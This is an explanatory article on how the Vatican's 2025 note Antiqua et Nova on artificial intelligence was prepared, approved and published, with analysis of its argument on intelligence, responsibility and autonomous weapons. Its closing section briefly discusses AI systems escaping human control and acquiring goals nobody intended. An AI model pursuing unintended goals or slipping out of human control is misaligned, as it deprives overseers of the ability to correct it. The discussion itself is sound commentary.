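# Antiqua et Nova: how the Vatican's 2025 note on artificial intelligence was written, approved and published

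## The Vatican's work on AI before the Note

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, whose Latin title means "ancient and new", is a note of 117 paragraphs on artificial intelligence and how it relates to human intelligence. Two departments of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church headed by the pope, issued it together on 28 January 2025. They were the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith (the doctrine dicastery) and the Dicastery for Culture and Education (the culture dicastery). By then Vatican officials had been meeting technology executives for about eight years, mostly in private, and Pope Francis had discussed AI in several messages and speeches.

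### The two departments

A dicastery is the Vatican's equivalent of a government ministry. A prefect heads it and acts in its name. A secretary ranks next, helps the prefect run it and directs the staff; some dicasteries have a secretary for each section. The pope appoints all of them for five-year terms. These rules come from *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), the constitution with which Francis reorganised the Roman Curia, the offices that help a pope govern the Church. Francis issued it on 19 March 2022, and it took effect on 5 June, replacing John Paul II's constitution of 1988 (Tornielli and Centofanti, 2022).

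The doctrine dicastery had until then been called the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. Aleteia (2022) reported that the new name came with two autonomous sections, which Francis had already provided for that February. The disciplinary section judges serious offences under church law. The doctrinal section promotes and protects Catholic teaching on faith and morals, and its duties include answering questions "arising from scientific advances and cultural developments". Any other department that wants to publish something touching on faith or morals must first submit the text to the doctrinal section for judgement, so a Vatican document on AI and the human mind would have gone there whichever office had started it.

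The culture dicastery combined two older bodies, the Pontifical Council for Culture and the Congregation for Catholic Education. Its education section deals with Catholic schools and universities. Its culture section manages the Holy See's relations with the arts, the sciences, technology and sport, and runs dialogues with people who profess no religion. The culture section handled the contacts with Silicon Valley, as its secretary, the Irish bishop Paul Tighe, had already done at the old Council for Culture.

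### Encyclicals, declarations and notes

Before the Note, Francis made his main statements on AI in messages and speeches, which popes issue often and which rank below encyclicals. Only a pope issues an encyclical. Adibuah, in *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?*, describes it as a letter mainly to the bishops, but also to Catholics and to people generally, on a social, moral or theological question. Francis's encyclical *Dilexit Nos*, of October 2024, also has a line on the need for poetry and love in an age of AI.

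Vatican departments can issue both declarations and notes. The doctrine dicastery rarely issues declarations. Aleteia (2024) counted none between *Dominus Iesus*, on Christ and the Church, in August 2000 and *Fiducia Supplicans*, on blessings, in December 2023. *Dignitas Infinita*, on human dignity, followed in April 2024. When the dicastery's prefect, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, presented it, he explained that he had called it a declaration rather than a note because the term marked "a text with a high doctrinal value", as America magazine reported. Notes are more routine. The Vatican lists the dicastery's notes, such as a 2007 doctrinal note on evangelization, alongside its instructions and clarifications. Nine months later, Fernández and his colleagues at the culture dicastery gave *Antiqua et Nova*, their text on AI, the lesser label of note.

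### The Minerva Dialogues

Tighe attended the first meeting between the executives and the Vatican, and he described it in The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work on Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026). At a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, a group that included Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how to get in touch with the Vatican. Salobir, a Dominican, had worked in banking and the media, and Crux (2018) described him as the head of Optic, a research network his order had founded to get the Church and the technology world talking. The executives then met senior Catholic officials in a Dominican library in central Rome. "They wanted to alert us to something that was coming," Tighe recalled. The speed of development struck him most, followed by the number of fields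 it would affect.

Accounts differ on who made the first move. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026), summarising an article by Elias Wachtel in The Atlantic, reports that the Vatican invited the technologists. Tighe said the opposite in 2026, as he had in December 2021, when he said of the Silicon Valley side that "they were the ones who did the inviting initially". His version is only one man's recollection, but it is probably the better one because he was there and his story stayed the same over more than four years.

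The meeting became a yearly event called the Minerva Dialogues, named after the church next door, Santa Maria sopra Minerva. Later participants included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft. The sessions are private, but Tighe explained how they worked in the 2021 interview published in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (Green, 2022). The Silicon Valley participants chose articles that people without technical training could follow, and the group discussed them. The Vatican's academics brought in ideas from Thomas Aquinas and medieval scholastic philosophy, which they then had to explain in terms the Silicon Valley participants could understand. Tighe thought much of the best conversation happened during the breaks, when people tried out ideas they would not have raised with the whole group.

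At first, the Vatican mainly learned from the dialogues. Tighe remembered a session on how AI could improve diagnosis and tailor treatment to each patient, where it occurred to him that in an unequal health system the same tools would widen the gap between patients. He also credited the dialogues with leading to a public conference, "The Common Good in the Digital Age", which the Council for Culture and the Vatican's department for human development held in September 2019. Speakers included Hoffman and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla. Hoffman said there that he looked for companies whose products appeal to a deadly sin, such as greed or envy, as Lyman (2019) reported in Fortune. Tighe took the remark as a joke with a serious point about how predictable human selfishness is and how easily a company can make money from it. That same month Francis warned that the misuse of AI and other new technologies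 could lead to "barbarism", according to Heilweil (2019), in *Deliver Us From A.I.?*.

### Francis's request and the Rome Call

By then Francis had personally asked Tighe to pursue the subject. Tighe told The Irish Times that in about 2018 the pope called him in and said some visiting business people had urged the Church to reflect on AI more deliberately. Tighe said Francis was no technologist but wanted him to develop "these contacts" and keep in touch. According to the 2021 interview, the visitors were ethically minded business leaders from Europe, so the request did not grow directly out of the Silicon Valley meetings. Tighe's work on it led to the Centre for Digital Culture, a unit of the Council for Culture. The request gave Tighe, a middle-ranking official at a small office, the pope's backing to work on AI, but he did not describe it as an order to prepare a document.

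Other Vatican bodies were meanwhile working on AI separately. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a consultative body of scientists, held a conference on the power and limits of AI in late 2016. The Council for Culture discussed AI at its full assembly in November 2017. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which had mostly dealt with questions such as abortion, euthanasia and genetic research, widened its scope to robotics and AI. In February 2020 it produced the best known of these early efforts, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry as partners. Aleteia's *Vatican offices release note on AI* (2025) describes the Rome Call as a pact and lists Cisco as a signatory too. Unlike the Minerva Dialogues, which were private conversations, the Rome Call was a public commitment signed by companies. Neither of the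 departments that later wrote the Note produced it, but the Note takes the phrase "epochal change" from Francis's address to the Academy for Life's assembly in February 2020.

Tighe told Green that "the Vatican is not the most coordinated administrative unit." He hoped that the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's central policy office, would coordinate the separate efforts on AI. He also thought it might be time to sketch what an eventual Vatican "intervention" on AI could look like, though he added, "I'm not talking encyclicals or anything." He considered work, bias and inequality the easy themes because Catholic social teaching already had categories for them. He was more interested in how AI was forcing people to ask again what makes someone human. He wanted the Church to insist on the importance of the body, against the idea that a person is information that happens to be stored in one.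 The Note, which came three years later, has a subsection on embodiment.

### ChatGPT and Francis's own statements

According to The Irish Times, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was the turning point because it made AI a subject for everyone. It also led the industry to consult clergy. In March 2023, the people behind chatbots were asking priests and ethicists what consciousness is, according to *AI and the meaning of life*, a Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' conference website.

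On 27 March 2023 Francis received that year's participants in the Minerva Dialogues, which the culture dicastery, by now in its new form, had organised (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with participants in the "Minerva Dialogues" meeting*, 2023). In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Francis (2023) said he believed AI could do good, provided its developers acted ethically, and welcomed an emerging consensus on values such as transparency, privacy and reliability. He said new technologies are ethically sound to the extent that they help people respect the dignity of every man and woman, and he applied this test to software that scores people. Data on past behaviour can carry society's prejudices, he said, and even when it is accurate nobody should use it to deny a person the chance to change. He also worried about inequality in wealth and in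 political and social influence.

In 2024 Francis took the subject to much larger audiences. Popes issue a message each year for the World Day of Peace on 1 January, and he devoted the 2024 message to AI. He called for an international treaty to ensure that AI is used ethically, according to an Associated Press report in America magazine. This was a political demand, much more specific than the previous year's general appeals for responsibility.

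His message for the World Day of Social Communications, dated 24 January 2024, was more spiritual. Francis called for a "wisdom of heart", the ability to see things as God sees them, to notice how they connect and to find out what they really mean. The two dicasteries present the Note as an answer to this call. They also use the message to support their argument that understanding meaning, as opposed to processing code, requires a personal subject.

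On 14 June 2024, Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, at their summit in Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He told them that AI could bring great advances or deepen injustice, and that the algorithms behind it were "neither objective nor neutral". The Note's footnotes give more of his argument. Francis said that people build a technology for a purpose, and that its use changes the power relations among them by enabling some people to do certain things and preventing others from doing them. He said the technology also reflects its builders' view of the world. If he was right, a user's good intentions are not enough, because some of the moral choices are made in the design.

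Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, reads the Note as a summary of earlier statements by the pope and Vatican bodies. The Note also drew on an academic source.

### The AI Research Group and its book

Tighe had concluded from the Minerva Dialogues that the Vatican needed to draw on much more of the Church's own expertise, and he looked for it in Catholic universities. He and Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre of Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in California, began gathering groups of scholars to discuss AI. By December 2021 the groups had been working for about two years but had never met in person because of the pandemic. Meeting online made it easier to include people from Asia and Latin America as well as the United States and Europe. Many members wrote for the special issue of the Journal of Moral Theology in which the interview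 appeared.

The AI Research Group of the Centre for Digital Culture very likely grew out of these discussions. Tighe did not use that name in 2021, but he said the work with the universities was based at the Centre, and the group's book came out in 2024 in association with the same journal. Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales edited the book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence: Ethical and Anthropological Investigations*. Pickwick, an academic imprint in Eugene, Oregon, published it as the first volume of the series "Theological Investigations of Artificial Intelligence".

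Catholics owe the book no more assent than any other work of theology. A Vatican department hosted the research group, but the book is neither a note nor a declaration. The Note cites it as scholarship, in a footnote that credits the group and the four editors and recommends about a hundred pages for "further discussion" of the ideas about human nature on which the Note relies. AI and Faith, an organisation that interviewed Tighe about the book for a podcast, overstated its standing by introducing it as the Vatican's own.

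## Drafting and papal approval, 2024 to January 2025

When the Note came out in January 2025, Bishop Paul Tighe explained to Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, why the two dicasteries had written it. The full transcript is in *Bishop Tighe*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales. Tighe had signed the Note, so he was in a position to know how it came about, but he was also presenting it to the public, and he said very little about how it was written.

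### Tighe's reasons for the Note

Tighe said the Note was partly a response to questions from bishops on their *ad limina* visits, since "the bishops want some orientation". The bishops of a country make these visits to Rome every few years to report to the pope and meet the officials of his departments. Tighe did not say which bishops had asked or exactly what they wanted to know. His explanation fits the Note's opening paragraphs, where the dicasteries say they are writing especially for people who hand on the faith, and name parents, teachers, pastors and bishops.

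ChatGPT had also made the subject urgent. Asked why the document was appearing then, Tighe said that "if we're honest" the reason was the public attention AI had received over the previous year and a half, now that anyone could use such tools. Teachers in particular wanted to know whether AI would help education or depersonalise it. But ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by then, so its arrival explains why the Vatican wanted a document but not why it came out in January 2025. Tighe mentioned no deadline or event that would account for the date.

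He spent longer on the need to bring scattered work together. He listed Francis's messages for the World Day of Peace and the World Day of Social Communications, the Rome Call, the meetings of scientists at the pontifical academies, and his own dicastery's work on education. He said all this had grown up "organically", and the idea was to make "something synthetic" that put the different perspectives in one place. In 2021 he had complained that the Vatican coordinated its work on AI poorly, and a joint document was one way to deal with that. The synthesis was selective, however. The Rome Call, for example, is not named in any of the Note's paragraphs.

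Tighe also wanted to connect the ethical issues to an account of what a human being is, because he thought international bodies had left that question open. By his account, people working on AI governance at the United Nations had recognised that AI raised questions about the future of humanity, but put them aside because views differed too much. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, had spoken of an "anthropological disruption", a phrase that stayed with him. He was also thinking of social media, which he said many people had embraced early without foreseeing the polarisation and fake news that followed.

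He said twice in the interview that the Note was not the final word on AI. L'Osservatore Romano, the Vatican's newspaper, ran two articles at the release with similarly modest headlines. One described the Note as a document that helps us ask ourselves the right questions, and the other as a guide to ethical developments in AI.

### How long the work took and how the departments shared it

The Note does not describe its own drafting, and Tighe gave Vatican News no starting date. He discussed the question in an episode of the podcast *Inside the Vatican* that America (2025) published on 13 February. America Media's chapter list for the episode includes a segment of just over two minutes on how long the Note was in preparation and why the Vatican released it when it did. Journalists had evidently been expecting the text for some time, since the podcast's host, Dulle (2025), called it "long-awaited"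 in an article three days after the release.

The footnotes in the Vatican's published text give firmer dates, at least for the last stage of drafting. Footnote 5 cites a web copy of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that launched AI as a field of research, and gives the access date as 21 October 2024. Somebody was therefore working on the references by that day, though the drafting could have begun much earlier. Francis published his encyclical *Dilexit Nos* three days later, and the drafters cited it in at least six footnotes. The latest clearly dated source is a speech Francis gave to Italian artisans on 15 November 2024. The drafters took from it a line about the craftsman who sees in inert matter a form that others cannot recognise, and used it as an example of practical intelligence. They were therefore still adding material no more than sixty days before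 Francis approved the text.

Accounts of how the two dicasteries shared the work are vague. America's report on the release called the Note a joint effort. Periódico Avenida's *La inteligencia artificial es una oportunidad pero con riesgo de esclavitud* (2025) called it the fruit of "mutual reflection" between them. National Catholic Register's *Cardinal Fernández*, which draws on remarks by the doctrine dicastery's prefect, described it as one of that dicastery's documents, written in collaboration with the culture dicastery. The Irish Times profile of Tighe said his dicastery published it jointly with the doctrine dicastery. The last two articles each put first the dicastery of the man they were about, so neither description is much use as evidence of who led the work.

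The culture dicastery could bring its contacts in Silicon Valley and its research group. According to the Register, in July 2023 it had also published an introduction to a 140-page ethics handbook that an institute at Santa Clara University had produced for technology companies. Tighe told Vatican News that the Note's emphasis on Catholic universities was "maybe" a "parochial interest for us here", the closest he came to linking a passage with his own department. The doctrine dicastery could bring *Dignitas Infinita*, its April 2024 declaration, which the Note relies on for much of its content on human dignity and the body. The culture dicastery's research group had written at length about both philosophy and practical questions, which weakens any guess that the doctrine dicastery handled the philosophy and left the practical questions to the culture dicastery.

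### The signatories and the unknown drafters

Four officials signed the Note: Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, prefect of the doctrine dicastery; Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, prefect of the culture dicastery; Msgr. Armando Matteo, secretary of the doctrinal section; and Tighe, secretary of the culture section. Nobody signed for the culture dicastery's education section, although eight paragraphs deal with education. Catholic World Report's *New Vatican document says AI should lead to ‘a renewed appreciation’* (2025) named the two cardinals as the signatories.

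An official who signs a text takes responsibility for it on behalf of his department, whether he wrote all, some or none of it. The Note names no drafter, and neither does Tighe in his interview with Vatican News. The reports in America and the Register don't name one either, nor does the Irish Times in a long profile of Tighe, which would have been the natural place to credit him if he had written the Note. This evidence is not enough to attribute the text to Tighe, Fernández or any other individual.

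The same caution applies to the scholars around the culture dicastery. The Hillsdale Collegian's *A theology of machines* (April 2024) reported that Jordan Wales, an associate professor of theology, was advising the Vatican on AI. Wales belonged to the AI Research Group and was one of the four editors of its book. He may or may not have helped with the Note. The article described the group's general work and was published nine months before the Note appeared.

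### What the text shows about its making

The group's book mattered to the drafters, who cite it in footnote 14, on human nature, and again in footnote 98, where they recommend about a hundred more pages of it on the ethical questions. The Note follows the same order, with human nature first and ethics second. The footnotes are good evidence that the drafters knew the book, but since neither quotes it, they are weak evidence that its editors wrote the Note.

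Other details suggest several kinds of expertise, or at least careful checking. In footnote 93 the drafters explain that by "bias" they mean systematic error or prejudiced training data, not the "bias vector", a parameter inside a neural network. Few theologians would think to make that distinction. Most footnotes that cite *Dignitas Infinita* date it to 8 April 2024, but some in the passages on misinformation, privacy and war give 4 April. The inconsistency could have arisen because several people assembled the text, or because one person did it in a hurry. The Vatican labelled the Italian version the text and the English and Spanish versions translations, but the drafters could have worked in any of the three languages.

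Antiqua et Nova draws mainly on Pope Francis, and roughly half of its 215 footnotes cite him. His World Day of Peace message for 2024 and his speech to the G7 each appear in at least fourteen footnotes, his address to the Minerva Dialogues in at least seven, and his 2024 message on communications in at least six. The other citations range from Augustine and Aquinas to Alan Turing, Hannah Arendt and a UNESCO guide to AI in schools.

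### How paragraph 100 turns quotations into an argument

Paragraph 100 of *Antiqua et Nova* describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as able to identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It calls them a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the "unique human capacity for ...". Both phrases come from the World Day of Peace message, but the word "because", which makes the second the reason for the first, is the drafters' own.

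The next sentence of Antiqua et Nova opens with "for this reason" and turns to the G7 speech, which Francis gave six months after the message came out. It recalls that he called for states to reconsider developing these weapons and to prohibit their use, starting with a commitment to greater human control. It then quotes his conclusion: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

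A weapon's inability to make moral judgements is not enough to show that nobody should use it, since landmines and bullets cannot make them either. The argument in paragraph 100 also needs the unstated premise that only someone capable of moral judgement may choose whom to kill. Antiqua et Nova lays the basis for this premise earlier. It argues in paragraph 39 that, of a human and a machine, only the human is a moral agent who acts freely and accepts the consequences. It adds in paragraph 44 that it must be possible to identify who is responsible when an AI system acts. An autonomous weapon meets neither condition, because the thing that selects the target cannot answer for the choice. Greater accuracy would not meet this objection, and paragraph 101 allows that such machines may kill "with precision".

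One of two further supports in the footnotes to paragraph 100 is a sentence from the G7 speech about safeguarding "a space for proper human control" over the choices of AI programs. In Dulle's longer quotation from the speech, this sentence comes straight after Francis's warning that people would have no hope if they had to depend on the choices of machines. The drafters attached the warning to paragraph 44, on responsibility in general, and kept the sentence about control for paragraph 100, on weapons. Francis's words covered AI programs of every kind, so the drafters were applying a general principle to weapons, its hardest case.

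The other support comes from the Holy See's mission to the UN, which told a disarmament meeting on 3 April 2024 that these weapons can never be morally responsible subjects capable of complying with humanitarian law. This adds a legal reason to the moral one, but the diplomats objected only to weapons "that lack the appropriate human control", which is narrower than Francis's unqualified rule about machines and killing. Antiqua et Nova never defines how much control is enough. A government that has one officer supervising a large group of drones could claim to respect the paragraph, and critics could cite the paragraph's last sentence to dispute that claim.

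### Little new ground

Gerard O'Connell, America's senior Vatican correspondent, wrote on the day of the release that the Note was "breaking little new ground". He credited it with bringing together Christian tradition, the Second Vatican Council and the teaching of recent popes, especially Francis. Tighe came close to conceding the point when he answered Vatican News's first question, which was what was new in the document. He said it brought together reflections that had been developing for years, but he went further than O'Connell in claiming that it gave them "a unity of vision".

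O'Connell is right about weapons, since the call for a ban in paragraph 100 is Francis's own. Tighe has a better case in the passages on the word "intelligence". Francis had remarked in his 2024 communications message that using the word for AI "can prove misleading", and the dicasteries explain why in paragraphs 7 to 35. They argue that people in AI research judge intelligence by whether a system performs tasks successfully, whereas human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. They explain what the first approach leaves out with Aquinas's distinction between *ratio*, which is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth on which that reasoning depends. In a footnote, they hold that even a future artificial general intelligence that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature".

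O'Connell could fairly reply that the parts of the argument were old, since Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century and the remark about the word was Francis's. But the drafters had to connect those parts, and unlike in paragraph 100, they had to supply much of the argument themselves.

### The audience of 14 January 2025

Francis approved the Note on the afternoon of Tuesday, 14 January 2025, two weeks before its release. The official list for that day, the Holy See Press Office's *Audiences* (2025), shows that he received the four men who signed the Note: Fernández, Tolentino de Mendonça and their secretaries, Matteo and Tighe. The list does not give the subject of the meeting, but the Note's closing formula states that Francis "approved this Note and ordered its publication" at an audience that day with "the undersigned Prefects and Secretaries" of both dicasteries. A Latin line meaning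 "from the audience of 14 January 2025" appears beneath the signatures, with the name Franciscus.

The formula and the list both record that all four were there, so accounts of the approval that mention only Fernández are incomplete. The meeting is easy to confuse with one the previous morning, when Fernández had also seen the pope. The Holy See Press Office's *Audiences* (2025) for 13 January lists him without the other three and does not connect that meeting with the Note.

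The formula records that Francis accepted the text and ordered its publication. It contains nothing about him writing or revising any of the text, and the Note remained a document of the two dicasteries. His words appear throughout the Note because the drafters quoted him often.

Vatican City's first decree on AI had just come into force, the National Catholic Register reported. It banned discriminatory uses and set up a commission to oversee experiments, but it applied to the institutions of the city state and not to the whole Roman Curia. The Register also noticed the audience and guessed that the four men had been there about the AI document, which it thought the pope had probably signed. On 15 January Fernández told the newspaper that his dicastery was working on several other texts, including ones on monogamy, slavery and the place of women in the Church, but that the one on AI would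 come first, "at the end of the month".

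## Publication on 28 January 2025: date, title and structure

The Holy See Press Office released the Note in its daily bulletin on Tuesday, 28 January 2025, two weeks after Francis had approved it. The office's English list for the day (Holy See Press Office, 2025) begins with the Note, with "Artificial" misspelled in the title, and continues with the day's resignations and appointments and a papal message to a conference in Havana.

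There was probably no press conference about the Note. The Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2025) announces one for 11.30 that morning, but its subject was a summit of world leaders on children's rights. The Press Office's list of bulletin items for all of January includes no press conference on the Note, and its *Other information* (2025), a page of press releases from various church bodies, lists no presentation of it. An informal briefing might not have reached these lists, but a formal presentation by the two prefects almost certainly would have.

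The doctrine dicastery presented two of its later notes in public. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Presentation of the Note Mater Populi Fidelis* (2025) gave the details of a 90-minute meeting on 4 November 2025 about a note on titles of the Virgin Mary. The Holy See Press Office, in its *Notice of Press Conference* (2025) of 24 November, invited journalists to a press conference the next day on *Una Caro*, a note on monogamy. Fernández and Matteo, who had both signed the AI document, were on the programme both times. The modest rank of a note therefore doesn't explain why *Antiqua et Nova* was published without a presentation.

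### The languages

The Vatican's bulletin carried the Note in Italian, English and Spanish. Aleteia described it that day as a 35-page document available only in those languages. The Vatican's website now also has German and French versions. The Holy See's publishing house, Libreria Editrice Vaticana, also published a small 126-page Italian paperback, *Nota Antiqua et nova sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e intelligenza umana* (2025).

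In the bulletin, the Press Office labels the Italian version "text" and the other two "translation", which shows that it treated the Italian as the reference. The labels are weak evidence of the drafting language, because a group can write in English, translate into Italian and then publish the Italian as the text. The separate English page that the Vatican posted the same day has no "translation" label.

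Comparing the English and Italian versions doesn't show which language the note was first written in. In paragraph 10 the dicasteries reject the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and machines. In the English version, this assumption "does not capture the full scope of the concept", while the Italian has the softer *non sembra*, "does not seem to". A translator could have dropped the hedge when translating into English or added it when translating into Italian. The Italian version also gives "narrow AI" and "Artificial General Intelligence" in English next to the Italian terms, but Italian writers on computing often do this, so it isn't evidence of an English original.

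### The memorial of Thomas Aquinas

The closing formula dates the Note to "the Liturgical Memorial of Saint Thomas Aquinas", the thirteenth-century Dominican philosopher and theologian. A memorial ranks below a feast in the Church's calendar, though people often call 28 January his feast. The dicasteries did not explain why they chose the day, but they relied on Aquinas for a central part of their account of intelligence.

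Paragraph 14 covers Thomas Aquinas's distinction between intellect and reason. A person who sees at once that a whole is greater than its part is using intellect, and a person who works through a proof is using reason. Antiqua et Nova stresses that these are two ways in which a single intelligence operates.

In a footnote, the dicasteries claim only that Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a popular book on the psychology of judgement, "echoes elements" of the distinction. The comparison is loose, because Kahneman's fast thinking is often wrong, whereas intellect in Aquinas's sense is a grasp of what is true.

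Antiqua et Nova compares people with machines in paragraphs 30 to 35, relying mostly on the body, personal history and relationships. It never describes computers as having reason without intellect. Aquinas appears in at least six footnotes, all attached to paragraphs 13 to 17, so his direct contribution is to the account of human beings, and the reader has to apply it to AI.

Fernández had announced the timing on 15 January, five days before Donald Trump took office, so later events that month had less to do with the date. Aleteia pointed out that the Note came days after President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI in the United States, and while new Chinese AI was unsettling the stock market.

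### The title

Vatican documents usually take their titles from their opening words, known as the incipit. In English the Note opens "With wisdom both ancient and new", followed by a reference to Matthew 13:52. The title is Latin, but the Vatican's website offers no Latin version of the Note. The Italian text in the Vatican's bulletin and the Vatican's Spanish version both have the words "Antiqua et nova" in square brackets before the first sentence. The English version omits them.

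In the verse from Matthew, Jesus compares a scribe who has learned about the kingdom of heaven to a householder who brings new and old things out of his store. The Latin Bible has *nova et vetera*, "new things and old". *Antiqua et Nova* puts the old first and replaces *vetera* with *antiqua*, which also means "old" but is closer to "ancient". The "cf." before the reference indicates that the title alludes to the verse rather than quoting it. The Note itself starts with the new, explaining AI in its second part before turning to the Christian tradition in its third.

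On its own, *antiqua et nova* can mean "ancient and new things", as the corresponding phrase does in the Gospel, but in the Note's first sentence both adjectives describe wisdom.

The day after the release, the Franciscan ethicist Paolo Benanti (2025) used the title to introduce the document in *Il mondo dell'Intelligenza artificiale tra vecchio e nuovo*, an editorial for the newspaper Avvenire. He compared the present to the years around 1500, when voyages of discovery, the Reformation and new science upset the European order, and he quoted Hamlet's line that "the time is out of joint". At such a time, he wrote, the Note values the heritage of tradition, the *antiqua*, and is open to dialogue with the novelties of human progress, the *nova*. This fairly describes the Note's general attitude but explains the title less well, because in the Note's opening sentence the wisdom itself is both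 ancient and new, and in the Gospel the new things come out of the same store as the old.

Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, wrote in Commonweal that the title "echoes *Rerum novarum*" ("of new things"), Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers, which began modern Catholic social teaching. The dicasteries cite the encyclical in two footnotes, on the common good and on human dignity, but do not connect it with their title. The titles share little more than the word "new", which they use differently. Leo was referring to what Banchoff quotes as "the spirit of revolutionary change", which Leo regarded with suspicion, while in the Note "new" describes wisdom. Banchoff's comparison is more useful for placing the Note in Catholic social thought than for explaining where its title came from.

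### The six parts

| Part | Paragraphs | Number | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1–6 | 6 | Gives the reasons for writing and the intended readers |
| II. What is Artificial Intelligence? | 7–12 | 6 | Shows that AI researchers define intelligence by performance |
| III. Intelligence in the Philosophical and Theological Tradition | 13–35 | 23 | Sets out a wider account of human intelligence, then the limits of AI |
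| IV. The Role of Ethics | 36–48 | 13 | Places moral responsibility with people and gives tests for judging AI |
| V. Specific Questions | 49–107 | 59 | Applies these ideas to ten areas |
| VI. Concluding Reflections | 108–117 | 10 | Calls for wisdom to match the growth in human power |

The fifth part has 59 of the 117 paragraphs, just over half. Its ten headings cover society, human relationships, the economy and labour, healthcare, education, misinformation, privacy, the environment, warfare and people's relationship with God. Human relationships and education have the most paragraphs, with eight each, while the environment has three.

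The dicasteries describe this part as a set of illustrations, not a complete treatment, but some of its rules are firm. They insist in paragraph 74 that decisions about treating patients "should never be delegated to AI", and in paragraph 62 that misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided. They are more tentative about education, where they think clearer lines between proper and improper uses may emerge with time. In the meantime, they ask people to be open about when they have used AI. The final heading concerns God rather than a field of policy. Under it, the dicasteries warn against looking to AI for the meaning that they believe people can find only in God, and they call putting a human artefact in God's place idolatry.

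In its short last part, Antiqua et Nova asks people and institutions at every level, from families to international organisations, to judge particular uses of AI as their effects become clear. It then returns to wisdom, the word with which it began. It argues that having more information does not make someone wise, and that the wisdom people need "cannot be sought from machines".

Tommaso Scandroglio (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale senz'anima, la nota della Santa Sede*, divided the document more simply into two main sections, the first explaining why AI is not intelligent. He considered the Note the most important Church document on AI so far because it was so thorough and well connected. His division is useful because a single argument runs from the definition of intelligence in the early parts to the practical rules in the fifth.

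### From the meaning of intelligence to a rule about killing

The argument starts with the word "intelligence". In paragraph 7 the dicasteries quote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, in which the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Turing test, which a machine passes if someone cannot tell its behaviour from a person's, likewise depends on what a system produces, regardless of how it produces it.

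The dicasteries contrast this with their idea of intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, which develops in a body, over a personal history and among other people. Paragraph 33 gives an illness, an embrace of reconciliation and a sunset as examples of experiences a person can learn from. The dicasteries argue that a device that works only with data has nothing equal to such experiences.

Better performance by machines would not refute this, because the dicasteries reject performance as the standard, but that also makes it hard to know what evidence could count against their view. They accept in paragraph 3 that AI often matches or surpasses people in speed and skill at producing text and images. The English text is not quite consistent. In paragraph 32 the dicasteries write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves the future open, but in their footnote on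 artificial general intelligence they rule out in advance that such a system could be more than functional.

Banchoff found the case for separating human from machine intelligence convincing for now, but he was less sure about the future. He thought the dicasteries had not fully addressed AI's growing ability to simulate a caring person, and he called it "far from certain" that their statement about empathy would remain true. He also conceded that the distinction might disappear if scientists ever explained consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduced them in machines. The dicasteries could not accept that possibility without giving up their account of the soul.

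Antiqua et Nova concludes from this account of intelligence, in paragraph 35, that AI is "a product" of human intelligence and should not be seen as an artificial form of it. Part IV turns to the people responsible for AI. The fact that people made something does not by itself prove that it can never be responsible for anything. The dicasteries give a further reason in paragraph 39, where they hold that only a human being acts freely and has a conscience. Someone who doubts that machines will always lack freedom and conscience can still accept the practical rule in paragraph 44, that humans should keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, because courts and victims need somebody who can answer for a decision.

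The dicasteries assign this responsibility to developers, managers and users. Paragraph 46 says that users remain responsible for the power they have delegated. The dicasteries admit that complex neural networks make it difficult to work out how a system reached a result, and so to decide who is to blame when it goes wrong. They therefore ask for accountability at each stage of the decision.

In part V, *Antiqua et Nova* applies the argument to decisions about life and death. Doctors may use AI to help with diagnosis, but a human must decide on the treatment. For war, the dicasteries adopt Francis's rule that no machine should ever choose to kill. This rule is stricter than a demand for accountability, because an army could not satisfy it just by naming a responsible officer.

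Andrea Tornielli's editorial *AI*, published in L'Osservatore Romano on 7 February 2025, followed much the same order. He began with AI's misleading name, then discussed AI as a tool that performs tasks without thinking, and then the responsibility of the people who design and use it. Near the end he called it unacceptable to entrust a machine with the choice to take human lives. He did not discuss existential risk, which the dicasteries address right after their paragraph on autonomous weapons.

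### Keeping control, and existential risk

The dicasteries raise the problem of control in paragraph 45. AI systems may learn without supervision and follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct, but they "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". The dicasteries warn that as the systems become better at learning independently, people may become less able to control them. They then ask how to make sure that AI works for people and not against them.

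The dicasteries offer only general answers. In the next paragraph they call for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and for regulation that keeps organisations accountable. They do not explain how developers could check for these qualities if nobody can follow a system's reasoning. The statement about goals is also too simple, because training can give a system a goal that nobody intended. Many AI safety researchers worry about this possibility, but the dicasteries do not consider it.

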